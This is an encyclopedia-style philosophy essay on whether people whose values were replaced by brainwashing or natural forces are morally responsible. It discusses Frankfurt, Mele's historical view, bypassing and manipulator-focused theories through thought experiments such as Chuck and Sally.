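# Brainwashed agents, bypassing and responsibility for implanted values

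## Responsibility, values and the question of history

In the philosophy of moral responsibility, a brainwashed agent is an imagined person whose values someone else replaces, usually overnight and without her consent, and who then willingly acts on the new ones. Philosophers disagree about whether she is to blame for those actions. Their disagreement reflects a more general one about whether responsibility depends only on what a person is like when she acts or also on how she became that way. Much of the debate relies on stories about replaced values, but their implications are hard to judge without a few definitions.

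### Responsibility for an action

A person is morally responsible for an action, roughly, if it is fair to blame or praise her for it. Acting intentionally is not enough. Alfred Mele (2025) points out in *Moral Responsibility* that small children act intentionally well before they can be morally responsible. Philosophers usually describe what these children lack as a form of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* begins with a common-sense version, on which a person has this control only if she could have done something else.

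Sometimes a person is responsible for an action even though she had very little control over it when she did it. The standard example is a drunk driver. In Mele's version, which Cyr retells in *Review of Alfred Mele’s Manipulated Agents*, Van is so drunk that he does not realise he is impaired, and he unwittingly kills a pedestrian. He still seems responsible for the death, provided that he was responsible for getting so drunk. If other people had forced the alcohol down his throat and put him in the car, he would not seem responsible. Van inherits his responsibility for the death from his responsibility for the drinking. Direct responsibility is responsibility that is not wholly inherited from responsibility for something else.

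No one disputes that Van's history matters. Cyr points out in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists* that the distinction between direct and inherited responsibility is itself historical, so anyone who accepts it already accepts that the past can matter in cases like Van's. The dispute is about direct responsibility, so from here on "responsible" means "directly responsible" unless the text says otherwise.

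Determinism is the thesis that at every moment there is exactly one physically possible future, given the past and the laws of nature. Compatibilists hold that people could be free and morally responsible even if determinism were true. Incompatibilists deny this, and some argue against it using stories of manipulated people. De Marco and Cyr set out this argument in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*.

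Compatibilists have a particular reason to care about history. They need to explain what distinguishes actions people are responsible for from other actions, and they cannot appeal to an absence of causes stretching back before the agent's birth. They must therefore look at how the agent's mind is arranged when she acts, how it came to be arranged that way, or both. This is why most of the argument over history is among compatibilists. However, Cyr notes that incompatibilist theories of responsibility divide along the same line, and Mele thinks that incompatibilists who believe in moral responsibility should give history a role too.

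### Values and control over them

Mele uses the word "value" in a deliberately thin sense. A person values something at a given time if and only if, at that time, she is motivated towards it and believes it to be good. A man who craves a cigarette but thinks smoking entirely bad does not value smoking, nor does a woman value opera if she thinks it a fine thing but feels no pull towards it. The definition is broad enough to include both a liking for long walks and devotion to one's children, and a man who enjoys cruelty and believes it good also values it. Mele offers the definition to clarify what he means when he describes somebody's values as erased or implanted, not as a theory of what valuing really is.

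A person's internal condition is everything psychologically true of her at a time, including her beliefs, desires, values and abilities, but excluding any facts about how she came to be that way. If Anna seems to remember spending years learning to be patient, that apparent memory is part of her internal condition. The fact that she spent those years learning is not part of it, so someone with convincing false memories could have the same internal condition without having done any of that learning.

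Among the things in an ordinary adult's internal condition are her capacities for mental control, meaning her abilities to do something about her own desires, beliefs and values. Mele gave a list of them in an earlier book, and De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One’s Mental Life*, quotes it in full. In plain words, a person with these capacities can:

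- strengthen or weaken a desire so that it fits her judgment about what she should do;
- bring her emotions into line with what she thinks of the situation;
- stop a wish from bending her beliefs, for instance by biasing how she reasons, when the result would break her own standards for what to believe;
- assess her values and principles rationally, and identify with them on the basis of informed, critical reflection;
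- change those values and principles if she judges that they need changing.

Suppose a colleague gets the promotion Maria wanted. She is furious, and when somebody hints that he cheated, she finds the rumour easy to believe. Then she notices how much she wants it to be true. She checks, finds no basis for it, and over the next week talks herself out of her anger, since he did nothing to deserve it. Later she wonders why a job title upset her so much, decides she has come to care about rank more than she thinks anyone should, and starts trying to care less. Maria has used nearly every capacity on the list, and she might have failed at any point. People have these capacities to some degree, and having them does not guarantee using them well. De Marco adds that having them is not enough to make a person responsible for a given action.

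### Frankfurt and Watson

The non-historical view, which Mele and others call internalism, holds that a person's direct responsibility for an action depends only on her condition when she acts or just before. Its most influential defender is Harry Frankfurt, whose theory begins from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. P. S. Greenspan illustrates the theory with an addicted smoker who does not want to be a smoker. She smokes because she has an immediate desire to, but she is unfree because that desire conflicts with what she wants on reflection. A smoker who is content both to have the craving and to act on it identifies with his desire, in Frankfurt's terms.

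This early version doesn't explain what happens when desires about desires conflict, and adding a third level to settle the second only moves the problem up. The supplement on current theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes how Frankfurt revised the theory. He first proposed that a person identifies with a desire if she has an unopposed higher-order desire to act on it and judges that further deliberation would not change her resolve. But an addict who had wearily given up struggling could pass that test, and she hardly seems to stand behind her addiction. So Frankfurt required the person to support the desire more actively, by being wholeheartedly behind it, with no reservations.

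In a 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, a leading historical compatibilist, Frankfurt added that the person's desires and attitudes must be fairly well integrated into the rest of her psychology, since otherwise they are not genuinely hers. Once these conditions are met, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way". In a passage that Cyr quotes, Frankfurt grants that a manipulator might succeed in giving someone a whole new character, and says that the person would then be responsible for the choices that flow from it, because circumstances beyond our control form all of us anyway. If natural forces can do that without taking away our responsibility, he sees no reason why another person's designs should take it away.

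Gary Watson reached a similar position. In 1975 he suggested explaining free agency through a person's "valuational system", her judgments about what is good, rather than through her higher-order desires. These judgments can agree or disagree with what moves her to act, and in his view a free agent is one in whom the two are in harmony. Like Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, this harmony is something a person either has or lacks when she acts. In 1999 Watson stated explicitly that, for a compatibilist, the conditions of free agency do not conceptually depend on where they came from.

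Watson himself raised a difficulty for this position in a 1987 essay on Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys with astonishing callousness after a life of almost unbroken abuse, youth detention and prison. Learning about that life gives a reader some reason to feel ambivalent about blaming him. A non-historical theorist can reply that a childhood like Harris's is a reason to suspect some present impairment, perhaps in the ability to grasp moral reasons, and that the impairment is what would excuse him. This reply is sound, but it fits the example imperfectly, because Watson took care not to suggest that Harris's past had left him incapable of responsible agency. If a reader remains ambivalent even on the assumption that Harris was unimpaired, the non-historical theorist has to find another explanation for the ambivalence or argue that it is unwarranted.

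### The historical thesis

On the historical view, which Mele calls externalism, a person's internal condition does not always settle whether she is directly responsible for an action. As Mele states the view, people are sometimes directly responsible for an action partly because of how they came to be in the internal condition that led to it. In such a case, there is another way they could have come to be in that condition, and if they had done so and still performed the action, they would not have been responsible for it, with everything else held fixed except what the difference in history entails.

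In *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), Michael McKenna considers two agents who are alike in all their non-historical properties just before they perform the same kind of action. He asks whether only one of them could act freely and responsibly, purely because their histories differ. Historical theorists say this is possible, and non-historical theorists deny it.

On the non-historical view, if two people perform the same action from the same internal condition and in the same outward circumstances, either both are responsible or neither is, whatever their histories. The non-historical theorist has to defend this claim for every such pair, while the historical theorist needs only one pair in which one person is responsible and the other is not. A single convincing example would therefore be enough to refute the non-historical view.

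Mele claims that responsibility "sometimes" depends on history, which does not mean that it always does, or that people escape blame for any value they did not choose. His thesis is also about whether someone is responsible at all. How responsible she is may be a separate question, and Cyr, who defends the non-historical view, accepts that two people in the same internal condition can differ in how responsible they are.

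Historical theorists often compare responsibility to a sunburn. A burn from a heating lamp is not a sunburn, even if no examination of the skin could tell the two apart, because a sunburn is by definition caused by the sun. Similarly, a perfect copy of a dollar bill from a private press is still counterfeit. An object's weight and shape, by contrast, don't depend on how it came to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement calls such properties snapshot properties, because they depend only on how things stand at a moment. Frankfurt thinks that being responsible is a snapshot property, while Mele thinks that it depends, at least sometimes, on history.

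The comparison shows that the historical view is coherent, since two things can be alike in every present respect and still differ in some property. It gives no reason to think that responsibility is such a property. A doctor would treat the two burns in the same way, and Frankfurt could say that we should likewise blame people according to their present condition. To support the view further, the historical theorist has to describe two people who are alike in the present but seem to differ in responsibility, and then say which feature of their histories makes the difference.

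### Bypassing, coercion and persuasion

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) describes two main proposals about what that feature is. Some philosophers think it is the presence of a manipulator, so that what matters is being subject to another agent's will. Others, including Mele, appeal to bypassing. A process bypasses a person's capacities for mental control when it produces an attitude in her without engaging them. The capacities themselves may still work perfectly well. For example, Maria could wake up tomorrow as able as ever to examine her values, but with a contempt for her colleagues that she had no chance to examine before she acquired it.

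Coercion differs from bypassing. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint leaves his victim's values unchanged and relies on them. She gives up the money because she cares more about staying alive, and she knows that he is forcing her. Someone who acquires a new value through bypassing may feel no pressure at all, because bypassing has changed what she wants.

Ordinary persuasion can also change what a person wants, but it does so by giving her something to consider, which she can weigh and turn down. Bypassing depends on whether the person's capacities had any part in producing the attitude, and the route into the brain is at best a rough guide to that. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes a distinction based largely on that route, from the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. Indirect interventions are stimuli that a person perceives and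 that pass through her mind, even if she never consciously registers them, while direct interventions reach the brain by some other route, as electrical or chemical events. All conscious communication is indirect, but so is a message that flashes up too briefly to notice, which goes in through the eyes yet gives its target no more to assess than an electrode would.

Defined this way, bypassing is common, and much of it is harmless. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, borrows examples from McKenna. Bad digestion can briefly alter a person's attention, and a spike in blood sugar can affect how she deliberates, but it would be odd to excuse her decision for that reason. De Marco therefore rejects the simple rule that a person never acts freely on an attitude she acquired through bypassing and neither arranged nor consented to. Bypassing theorists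 generally reject it too, and add further conditions about, for example, how large the change was and whether she could resist the new attitude or get rid of it before she acted.

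## Thought experiments in which a person's values are replaced

Historical theorists need to compare people who are alike now but acquired their values differently. Such pairs are rare in ordinary life, because someone who has grown cruel over twenty years usually differs in many present ways from someone who turned cruel last night, so philosophers invent them. Mele told an interviewer for the Social Trends Institute that nearly all the experiments in his 2019 book on manipulated agents are thought experiments, which feature science fiction rather than science.

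### Three pairs of people

In *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, Matheson (2018) retells a story that goes back to Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works constantly at being a good teacher, researcher and colleague. Beth, in the same department, is just as talented but prefers other pursuits and does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth and brings in psychologists, who discover that Ann is so industrious because of how she ranks her values. Neuroscientists then give Beth the same ranking and erase whatever competes with it. Beth is now as devoted to the job as Ann, and on critical reflection she supports her new way of life just as fully. Matheson says that Beth intuitively seems not to be responsible for what she does next, at least at first.

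Mele's best-known pair of cases involves murder. In one, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but he sometimes felt guilty or squeamish and occasionally thought of stopping. He wanted to be someone who does as he pleases, and he despised conventional morality as a system for weaklings. So he freely set out to get rid of his qualms, acting cruelly more and more often until he had no mercy left. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man, Don.

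As a teenager, Sally came to see herself as self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel, and unlike Chuck, she worked hard to become kinder. She is now so gentle that the thought of killing a fly disturbs her, and seriously hurting anyone is not an option for her. One night, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's but leave her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She never liked him, but the desire still surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and sees no reason to hold back if she can get away with it. She kills him that afternoon. In a 2016 version by Mele, where she is still called Beth, the psychologists undo their work the following night and she wakes up as sweet as ever. Mele considers Chuck responsible for killing Don, but he can't see Sally as responsible for killing George.

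The third pair, which De Marco takes from Mele, involves a change for the better. Pat felt guilty about being a mediocre father, so he spent years carrying out a plan to improve. He now cares so much about his children that he could not refuse to make certain sacrifices for them, although nothing is wrong with his self-control. He takes out a large loan to pay for his daughter's first year at an expensive college. Paul is a mediocre father who has always been content with his selfish values. While he sleeps, scientists give him much of Pat's value system and erase what conflicts with it. When he wakes, he remembers that his own daughter wants to go to an expensive college and wonders why he suddenly cares more about that than about the new car he wanted. He decides that he must have grown tired of being selfish, and later that day he takes out the same kind of loan. He could no more have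 refused than Pat could, yet only Pat seems to act freely.

### From a story to an argument

Mele uses these stories to test non-historical accounts of responsibility. He takes conditions that a non-historical theorist considers sufficient and describes two people who meet them but have different histories. Chuck and Sally are both as wholehearted and well integrated as Frankfurt requires when Chuck kills Don and Sally kills George. If Chuck is responsible and Sally is not, meeting Frankfurt's conditions is not enough. Since the two are so alike in what they value and how they decide, the natural conclusion is that how they came to be that way explains the difference in responsibility.

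A non-historical theorist might add that a responsible person must also be able to act otherwise, or to grasp moral reasons and act on them, and that Sally, with no mercy left in her, could do neither. Mele therefore revises the case so that Chuck has not quite finished hardening himself. He could still show mercy to Don, partly in response to moral reasons, though these reasons influence him very little, and he kills Don for fun. The psychologists then make Sally match this less hardened Chuck. She too could show mercy, but only because of values that they implanted. Mele still considers only Chuck responsible. He adds that he would judge Sally differently if some of her old values had survived and she could have used them to overcome her desire to kill.

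Sally's and Chuck's internal conditions don't match exactly. Sally remembers a life of kindness and is surprised to want George dead, whereas Chuck remembers a life of cruelty and is not surprised. This difference doesn't help Frankfurt, because both killers still meet his conditions. But someone could defend the non-historical view in general by proposing that a present feature of Sally, such as the clash between her memories and her motives, excuses her. To rule this out, the historical theorist would have to compare Sally with a woman who had the same memories and the same surprise but had reached that state without interference. It is hard to imagine such a woman, let alone to be sure whether she would be to blame.

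How much this matters depends on what a counterexample has to achieve. Mele has written that a case could refute every set of conditions compatibilists have proposed and still leave room for a better set that nobody has thought of. Matheson replies that a non-historical theorist could say the same to Mele about Sally, and he thinks this defence would be too easy in both debates. We can never rule out every possible future condition, so if a counterexample had to do that, none would ever refute a philosophical position. Matheson seems right that the non-historical theorist now has to produce the missing condition, but the argument from Sally stays provisional until it is clear that no such condition will work.

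The argument also works only if the verdict on Sally is correct. Björnsson doubts that it is in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, using a case of his own. Billy is a good father to three children aged two, four and five, until manipulators replace his values overnight with selfish ones. He could still respond to his children's needs, but he sneaks out to play golf and leaves them home alone. When Björnsson concentrates on the manipulation, Billy does not seem to blame, but when he concentrates on the fact that Billy could have stayed, Billy seems at least somewhat to blame.

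Björnsson's explanation is that we blame people for bad things when we think some shortcoming in their will explains those things, and that our interests affect what we see as the explanation. If lightning burns down a house, most people will say that the lightning explains the fire, but a fire engineer may say that the missing lightning rod does. An overnight reversal of values is so remarkable that we see it as the explanation of whatever follows, and Billy's will begins to look like a mere intermediate step. Björnsson thinks that we should judge blame from the everyday perspective, which starts from what the person's will was like. He concludes that we are under an illusion if we think that Billy is not to blame at all, though Billy may be much less to blame than a man who made himself selfish through years of bad choices.

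This account explains how the verdict could be mistaken but doesn't show that it is. Someone who thinks the reversal is the best explanation of Billy's behaviour can accept everything Björnsson says about the psychology of blame and still excuse Billy. Resolving the disagreement then depends on assessing Björnsson's separate argument for the everyday perspective.

### Changing one detail at a time

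In all these stories the manipulators act without consent. Suppose instead that Sally had hired the psychologists, knowing what they would turn her into. Like Van, the drunk driver, she would then be indirectly responsible for George's death, because she decided to hire them. Whether she would also be directly responsible is less clear, since her consent would not change her state of mind that afternoon or the way the psychologists worked on her brain. Bypassing theorists usually avoid this problem by limiting their claims to changes that the person neither arranged nor agreed to.

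Whether the change is for the better seems to matter less. In a companion story by Mele, manipulators replace Chuck's values with Sally's for a day. He spends it helping to build houses for a charity, then buys about fifty boxes of Girl Scout cookies and takes them to a homeless shelter. His motives are as pure as Sally's usually are, but Mele thinks he deserves no moral credit. If Mele is right, pity for a victim can't fully explain the verdict on Sally, because pity would give us no reason to withhold praise from Chuck. Chuck is an awkward test case, however, because many readers will hesitate to praise a serial killer for anything. Paul is a better one because he was only a mediocre father, so past crimes can hardly explain any hesitation to give him credit for the loan.

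The amount of change matters a great deal. De Marco describes Judith, a character based on one of Fischer's, in whom manipulators implant a desire to punch her friend Jane in the face, changing nothing else. The desire is strong enough to be difficult to resist, and Judith acts on it when she sees Jane the next day. De Marco calls manipulation like Judith's local and manipulation like Paul's more global. If Judith examined the urge, she might well reject it, because she would judge it by values that nobody tampered with. When Paul examines his new love for his children, he judges it by other values that the scientists implanted along with it.

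Judith's case therefore does little to support the historical view, even if everyone agrees that she did not act freely. Frankfurt could excuse her without mentioning the past, since she does not wholeheartedly endorse her desire, and others could point out how hard the desire was to resist. A manipulated person satisfies the non-historical conditions only when the manipulators also change the values by which she judges her desires.

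Mild manipulation seems not to excuse at all. Mele's character Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. He feels a few resistible urges to snack every day and occasionally gives in. A manipulator adds about one more urge a day by flashing subliminal messages at him, and Carl gives in to the added urges about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the manipulator caused the urge. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, points out that many possible cases lie between Carl's and Sally's. They can differ in how many attitudes the manipulators change, how central those attitudes are, and how able the person is to resist. He suggests that people in the middle of this range may be responsible, but less so than someone who was not manipulated.

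A person may still be responsible for an action after a drastic intervention if the intervention did not supply the motive. Mele imagines Phil, a kind man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is a fit target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next day, a Saturday, Phil spends several hours building houses for charity, as he often does at weekends. The only difference is that he now thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects that it would be hard to persuade most readers that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed. Matheson makes a similar point about Beth. If the neuroscientists had merely removed a few of her childhood memories and she had then sent someone a rude email, there would be no clear reason to excuse her. So interference with a person's brain cannot by itself excuse her.

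### Identity and character

Perhaps Sally is innocent because the psychologists got rid of her for a day and put somebody else in her body, and that person killed George. Mele acknowledges this worry in a note and refers readers to an earlier discussion. The story counts against this view, since the woman who wakes up remembers Sally's life and is surprised by the desire because she takes that life to be her own. But even if she is a new person, that would explain only why the old Sally is innocent, not why the new one is. The new person killed George wholeheartedly and with Chuck's values, so Frankfurt would have to blame her as much as Chuck. Readers who think that she is not to blame either still need an explanation, and the obvious place to look is how she came to have those values.

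In *Manipulated Agents*, a review of Mele's book of that name, Wenzel suggests a subtler way for Frankfurt to use this idea. Frankfurt could say that Sally doesn't really identify with her desire to kill, because on that day she is not herself. But Wenzel recognises that whether she identifies with the desire would then depend partly on her history. Frankfurt could then excuse Sally only by giving up the claim that it doesn't matter how she got that way.

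Another explanation is that Sally is not responsible for her new character. Chuck made himself what he is, whereas the psychologists made Sally what she was that afternoon. On this view, a person is responsible for an action only if she is responsible for the character that explains it. Mele rejects this principle, which would also excuse Chuck. Chuck became merciless by choosing to harden himself, and that choice came from an earlier character. He would have to be responsible for that character too, and so on back to early childhood, when he was responsible for nothing. Some philosophers, whom Matheson calls impossibilists, accept this result and conclude that nobody is ever responsible, because a responsible person would have to create herself. Anyone who blames Chuck needs a different principle.

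Mele's own explanation concerns the character that Sally lost. Before the psychologists intervened, she was so good that killing George was not an option for her. She was also responsible, to a significant extent, for being that good, because she had worked at it. Mele thinks these facts, together with how the killing came about, are enough to make her not responsible for it. He explains Chuck's day of charity similarly, because Chuck had made himself so bad that kindness was not an option for him. To test the idea, Mele invites readers to imagine the sweetest person they know in Sally's place and ask whether they would blame that person for the killing.

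The explanation fits Sally well but leaves two gaps. It doesn't clearly cover Beth, who seems no more responsible for her new diligence than Sally is for the killing. Nothing in Beth's story implies that hard work was unthinkable for her before, only that she preferred other things. It is also unclear how much Sally's excuse depends on her having earned her good character. If she had been born sweet and never had to work at it, most people who excuse her would probably still do so. According to De Marco, Mele suggests that his formal condition would still describe people who are not responsible if he removed the clause about responsibility for the old character. Sally may therefore be excused mainly because the change was sudden and large and bypassed her capacities for mental control.

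### Manipulators and blind forces

On a manipulator-focused view, Sally's responsibility is missing or reduced because she was subject to somebody else's will. The philosopher William Lycan expressed the basic idea by calling the victim another person's puppet. De Marco and Cyr compare several attempts to make it more precise:

- Gideon Yaffe imagines a child whom someone raises in a dark room to make him docile towards a monarch. The captor watches how the child develops and would correct him if he strayed, so fewer lives are open to him than to a child who ended up in a similar room by misfortune.
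- Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if someone else intended her to do it and intervened so that she did, unless she deliberately gave that other person the intention.
- Eric Christian Barnes thinks that full freedom requires creativity, meaning that the person could easily have done something that nobody had communicated to her. Manipulators take this away.
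- Marcela Herdova argues that the victim is the manipulator's tool, and lists typical signs of being one, such as the manipulator's having an interest in what the victim does.
- Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias ask where an action has its causal source. They look for the earlier event that would best predict the action if the circumstances varied. For a skilled manipulator's victim, this is the manipulator's decision and not her own.

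The standard objection to all manipulator-focused theories is that a person's values can be replaced without a manipulator. Mele suggested in 1995 that a person's values might reverse because she passed through a randomly occurring electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle, and he considers this no different from brainwashing. He says the same about a bizarre brain tumour. In De Marco and Cyr's version, an electromagnetic storm passes over the house of Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally. She wakes up with murderous values, thinks things over as Sally did, and kills her neighbour. Many people who excuse Sally will also excuse Natalie. A bypassing theorist can excuse both for the same reason, but a manipulator-focused theorist cannot, because nobody wanted Natalie to do anything.

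De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, report two replies to such blind-force cases. Deery and Nahmias accept that a person like Natalie is as responsible as anyone else. Yaffe holds that if the natural force works like a manipulator, keeping the person's development on a certain track, it undermines responsibility for the same reason a manipulator does. Otherwise, he sees no problem with holding the person responsible.

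Both replies are consistent, but they require us to treat Sally and Natalie very differently, even though each woke up with values she had not chosen and had no chance to examine beforehand. Frankfurt and Mele both think it makes no difference whether a person or a storm caused the change, but Frankfurt concludes that both women are responsible and Mele that neither is. The manipulator-focused theorist has to hold that the kind of cause does make a difference.

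Xiaofei Liu tries to make this easier to accept with the story of Plum, who lives among radio signals that a machine sends out at random. The signals influence his thinking, and he ends up killing White. Liu argues that Plum is not relevantly different from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so compatibilists should hold him responsible. De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly reverse Plum's values, he is in Natalie's position, and ordinary people are not. If they only prompt him, much as a friend's provoking remark might, he is responsible, but so is anyone a manipulator prompts just as gently. Neither version gives a bypassing theorist a reason to change her mind.

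A manipulator-focused theorist might accept that Natalie is responsible, so the most useful part of De Marco and Cyr's paper is a set of cases in which there is a manipulator but something goes wrong. Suppose that Sally's other neighbour, Henry, sees her getting rid of George's body, so she kills him too. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second killing. Or suppose that they had the wrong address and meant to operate on somebody else. It would be strange to excuse Sally for killing George in the original story but blame her for the killings in these cases. But Waller's and Barnes's conditions do not cover the unplanned killings, because nobody intended Sally to commit them or communicated them to her.

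Luck causes problems for other versions. On his first attempt, a novice surgeon succeeds by pure chance in giving a sweet woman called Nelida a killer's values, and he fails at every later operation. Nelida seems no more responsible than Sally. But the surgeon had so little control over the outcome that his decision predicts the killing less well than Nelida's own decision does, so Deery and Nahmias would have to count Nelida as the source of the killing. Waller can deal with this case because the surgeon intended the result and got it. But her condition also covers a friend who suggests that Carl eat a chocolate bar. She can reply that the suggestion may reduce Carl's responsibility only very slightly, but her condition doesn't explain why Sally's responsibility should be reduced more.

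In another story, a man called Mac is driving with a machine that can rewrite people's values by radio. His coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal hits a woman named Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She wakes up with new values and later kills her neighbour. In one version Mac has never heard of Claudia, while in the other he was on his way to manipulate her and would have done so later that day if the cup had not fallen. De Marco and Cyr argue that Deery and Nahmias would have to treat the two Claudias differently, because in the second version Mac's plan would have led to the killing even without the accident. Yet the accident changed Claudia in the same way both times, and Mac's unused plan hardly seems relevant to whether she is to blame.

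None of these cases is a problem for bypassing theorists, since each victim acts on values that she acquired through bypassing, whatever anyone intended. A case of Mele's is harder for bypassing theorists to explain. He imagines a goddess who designs a man, Ernie, as a fertilised egg so that he will perform a particular action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and nothing bypasses his capacities, but many people doubt that he is responsible for the action. Manipulator-focused theorists can explain that doubt more easily. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every view proposed so far has some counterintuitive consequence. They do not say which view is best, but they find that the cases favouring bypassing are much more varied than the familiar ones about storms and magnetic fields.

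## Conditions that define when bypassing removes responsibility

Bypassing theorists think that Sally, Paul and Natalie are not responsible because each acted on values they had no part in acquiring. To develop this into a theory, they have to state when bypassing removes responsibility. The simplest rule, which De Marco rejects, is that an action is never free if it comes from an attitude acquired through bypassing that the agent did not consent to.

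The rule gives the verdict these theorists want in all three cases. It also sensibly covers only actions that result from the attitude in question. In *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, De Marco (2021) imagines Paul honking obnoxiously at the car in front of him on his way to get the loan. The scientists' work has nothing to do with the honking, so Paul can be to blame for it.

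### Why bypassing is not enough

The rule fails because it covers too much. Besides bad digestion and blood sugar, McKenna mentions an unexpected remark about someone's abusive father. Suppose a bank manager hears such a remark at lunch from a person who knows nothing about his childhood. It leaves him wary for about an hour, during which he turns down a loan application he might otherwise have approved. He never considered the remark as a reason to distrust anybody, and he did not consent to its effect on him, so the rule implies that he did not turn down the application freely. But if his control over what he does is otherwise normal, it is hard to see why a passing mood should make him unfree.

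How Chuck had slept and what he had eaten no doubt affected his mood when he killed Don. If that were enough to make the killing unfree, the rule would fail at its purpose, which is to distinguish him from Sally.

Critics have sometimes attributed the rule to Mele. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman did so in an article on deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which doctors implant electrodes in the brain, and objected that the rule made his view too demanding. De Marco replies by citing passages from two books in which Mele explicitly rejects the rule. Bypassing theorists instead believe, in De Marco and Cyr's rough summary, that a person is not responsible for an action if it comes from attitudes that changed significantly through bypassing.

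### Measuring the size of a change

De Marco describes two ways of measuring a change in a person. One is by the number and centrality of the attitudes that changed, how much each one changed, and whether they include attitudes about her other attitudes. The other is by her abilities, such as how easily she can resist or alter the changed attitudes.

These measures can give different results. Judith, who wakes up with an urge to punch her friend, has acquired only one desire, and it is far from central to who she is, so her attitudes have changed little. But she finds the urge difficult to resist, so her abilities have changed considerably. If a man's tastes in food, music and clothes all shifted a little overnight, more of his attitudes would have changed than Judith's, but he could easily disregard any of the new tastes.

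A bypassing theorist who considered only a person's abilities would have trouble explaining why history matters, because those abilities are part of her present condition. Paul can assess his desires and act on his conclusions as well as Pat can. The scientists didn't change those abilities, but they changed the values that guide him when he uses them.

Whichever measure theorists prefer, they have to apply it to a particular action. De Marco imagines an offender who receives a drug to increase her empathy and, as a side effect, comes to prefer comedies. If the new preference is strong enough, it might threaten her freedom when she chooses a film, but it does not affect most of what she does.

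Nobody has worked out how large a change must be before it reduces responsibility at all. De Marco notes that the lower this threshold is, the more likely real people are to undergo changes that affect their responsibility.

### Mele's condition

Mele does not try to say how large a change has to be in general. He describes one extreme kind of change and claims that people who act on it are not responsible. An early version of his condition, from 2006, concerned only free action, and in 2013 Mele added that the agent is not morally responsible either. The version in his 2019 book has the label NFMR. As Mele states it, a man does not freely perform an action of a certain type, and is not morally responsible for it, if all of the following are true:

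1. For years, until manipulators got their hands on him, his values prevented him from acquiring even a desire to perform an action of that type, much less an intention to do so.
2. He was morally responsible for having long-standing values of this kind.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values and made the action attractive to him.
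4. The transformation ensures one of two things. Either he is able to do something else intentionally, but the only values that contribute to this ability are products of the manipulation and are radically unlike any that he lost, or his new values give him at least a "Luther-style" inability to do anything else.

Clause 1 makes the condition very narrow because it requires the agent's old values to have kept them from even wanting to do such an action. Having disliked the idea, or having always decided against it, is not enough. Sally fits, since her character left no room for a desire to hurt anyone seriously. Whether Paul fits depends on how we describe what he did. He had been wanting a new car, so he may well have thought of taking out a large loan to buy one. His old values ruled out borrowing a lot of money for his daughter's education, but not borrowing a lot of money in general.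 NFMR therefore applies to him only if clause 1 refers to the more specific type of action.

Clause 2 requires responsibility for the old values, which is probably more than Mele needs. It suits his strategy, though, because he thinks the strongest counterexamples to the non-historical view involve people who had worked successfully on their own characters before the manipulators intervened.

Under clause 3, the change must be recent, sudden and radical. It must also have happened without the man's consent, and he must not be responsible for it in any other way. He might be responsible if, for example, he had knowingly taken a drug that sometimes has this effect.

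The inability in clause 4 takes its name from Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other than make his protest. Daniel Dennett pointed out that such a remark need not be an admission of poor self-control. A person whose capacity for rational control is intact may be unable to do otherwise because he sees the situation so clearly. A father who could not bring himself to leave his child by the roadside has this sort of inability, unlike an addict who hates his addiction and cannot stop.

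Pat and Paul both have a Luther-style inability to refuse their daughters the money, so that can't be what makes Paul unfree. The inability matters in his case because it comes from the implanted values and he has nothing left of his own that could have led him to refuse.

The other half of clause 4 covers people who could have acted differently. It fits the version of Sally whom the psychologists modelled on a less hardened Chuck. She could have shown George mercy, but only by drawing on the faint concern for others that the psychologists had given her. Sally cared about others far more before she was brainwashed, and Mele allows for this by specifying that the new values may differ from the erased ones "in content or in strength".

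When De Marco quotes NFMR, he replaces "manipulation" with "bypassing", which changes the range of cases it covers. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so only De Marco's wording applies to her. Mele would presumably welcome this, since he treats natural forces and brainwashers alike. But De Marco's version also leaves out some people whom Mele's might include. Suppose a liar overturns a woman's values in a single evening with false but persuasive evidence. He has manipulated her, but she assessed the evidence and drew her own conclusions.

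### Three more versions of Paul

According to De Marco, Paul satisfies all four clauses. For years he had endorsed selfish values that ruled out wanting to make this sacrifice. Scientists then reversed those values overnight without asking him, and now he cannot refuse. But with only a small change to his story, he would no longer meet the condition.

If Paul had asked for the operation, he would not meet the requirement that he did not consent. De Marco thinks that an intervention does not fully bypass a person's capacities for mental control if she gives informed consent, because she has used those capacities to assess the change beforehand. Paul might then deserve some credit for the loan, much as he would if he had improved himself by slower means.

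Now suppose that Paul never asked for anything but had been less selfish. Once or twice a year, he briefly wanted to pay for his daughter's education. The scientists do the same thing as in the original story, and he takes out the loan with the same conviction. He now fails clause 1, because his old values did allow the desire. Many readers will still feel much the same about him as about the original Paul.

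In a third version, the scientists spend ten years giving Paul Pat's values, making a change every few nights that is too small for him to notice. The overall change is neither sudden nor very recent, so he does not meet clause 3. In one way he is worse off than the original Paul, who woke up surprised and wondered what had happened to him. But he has lived with each change for a long time and has had many chances to think about what he cares about.

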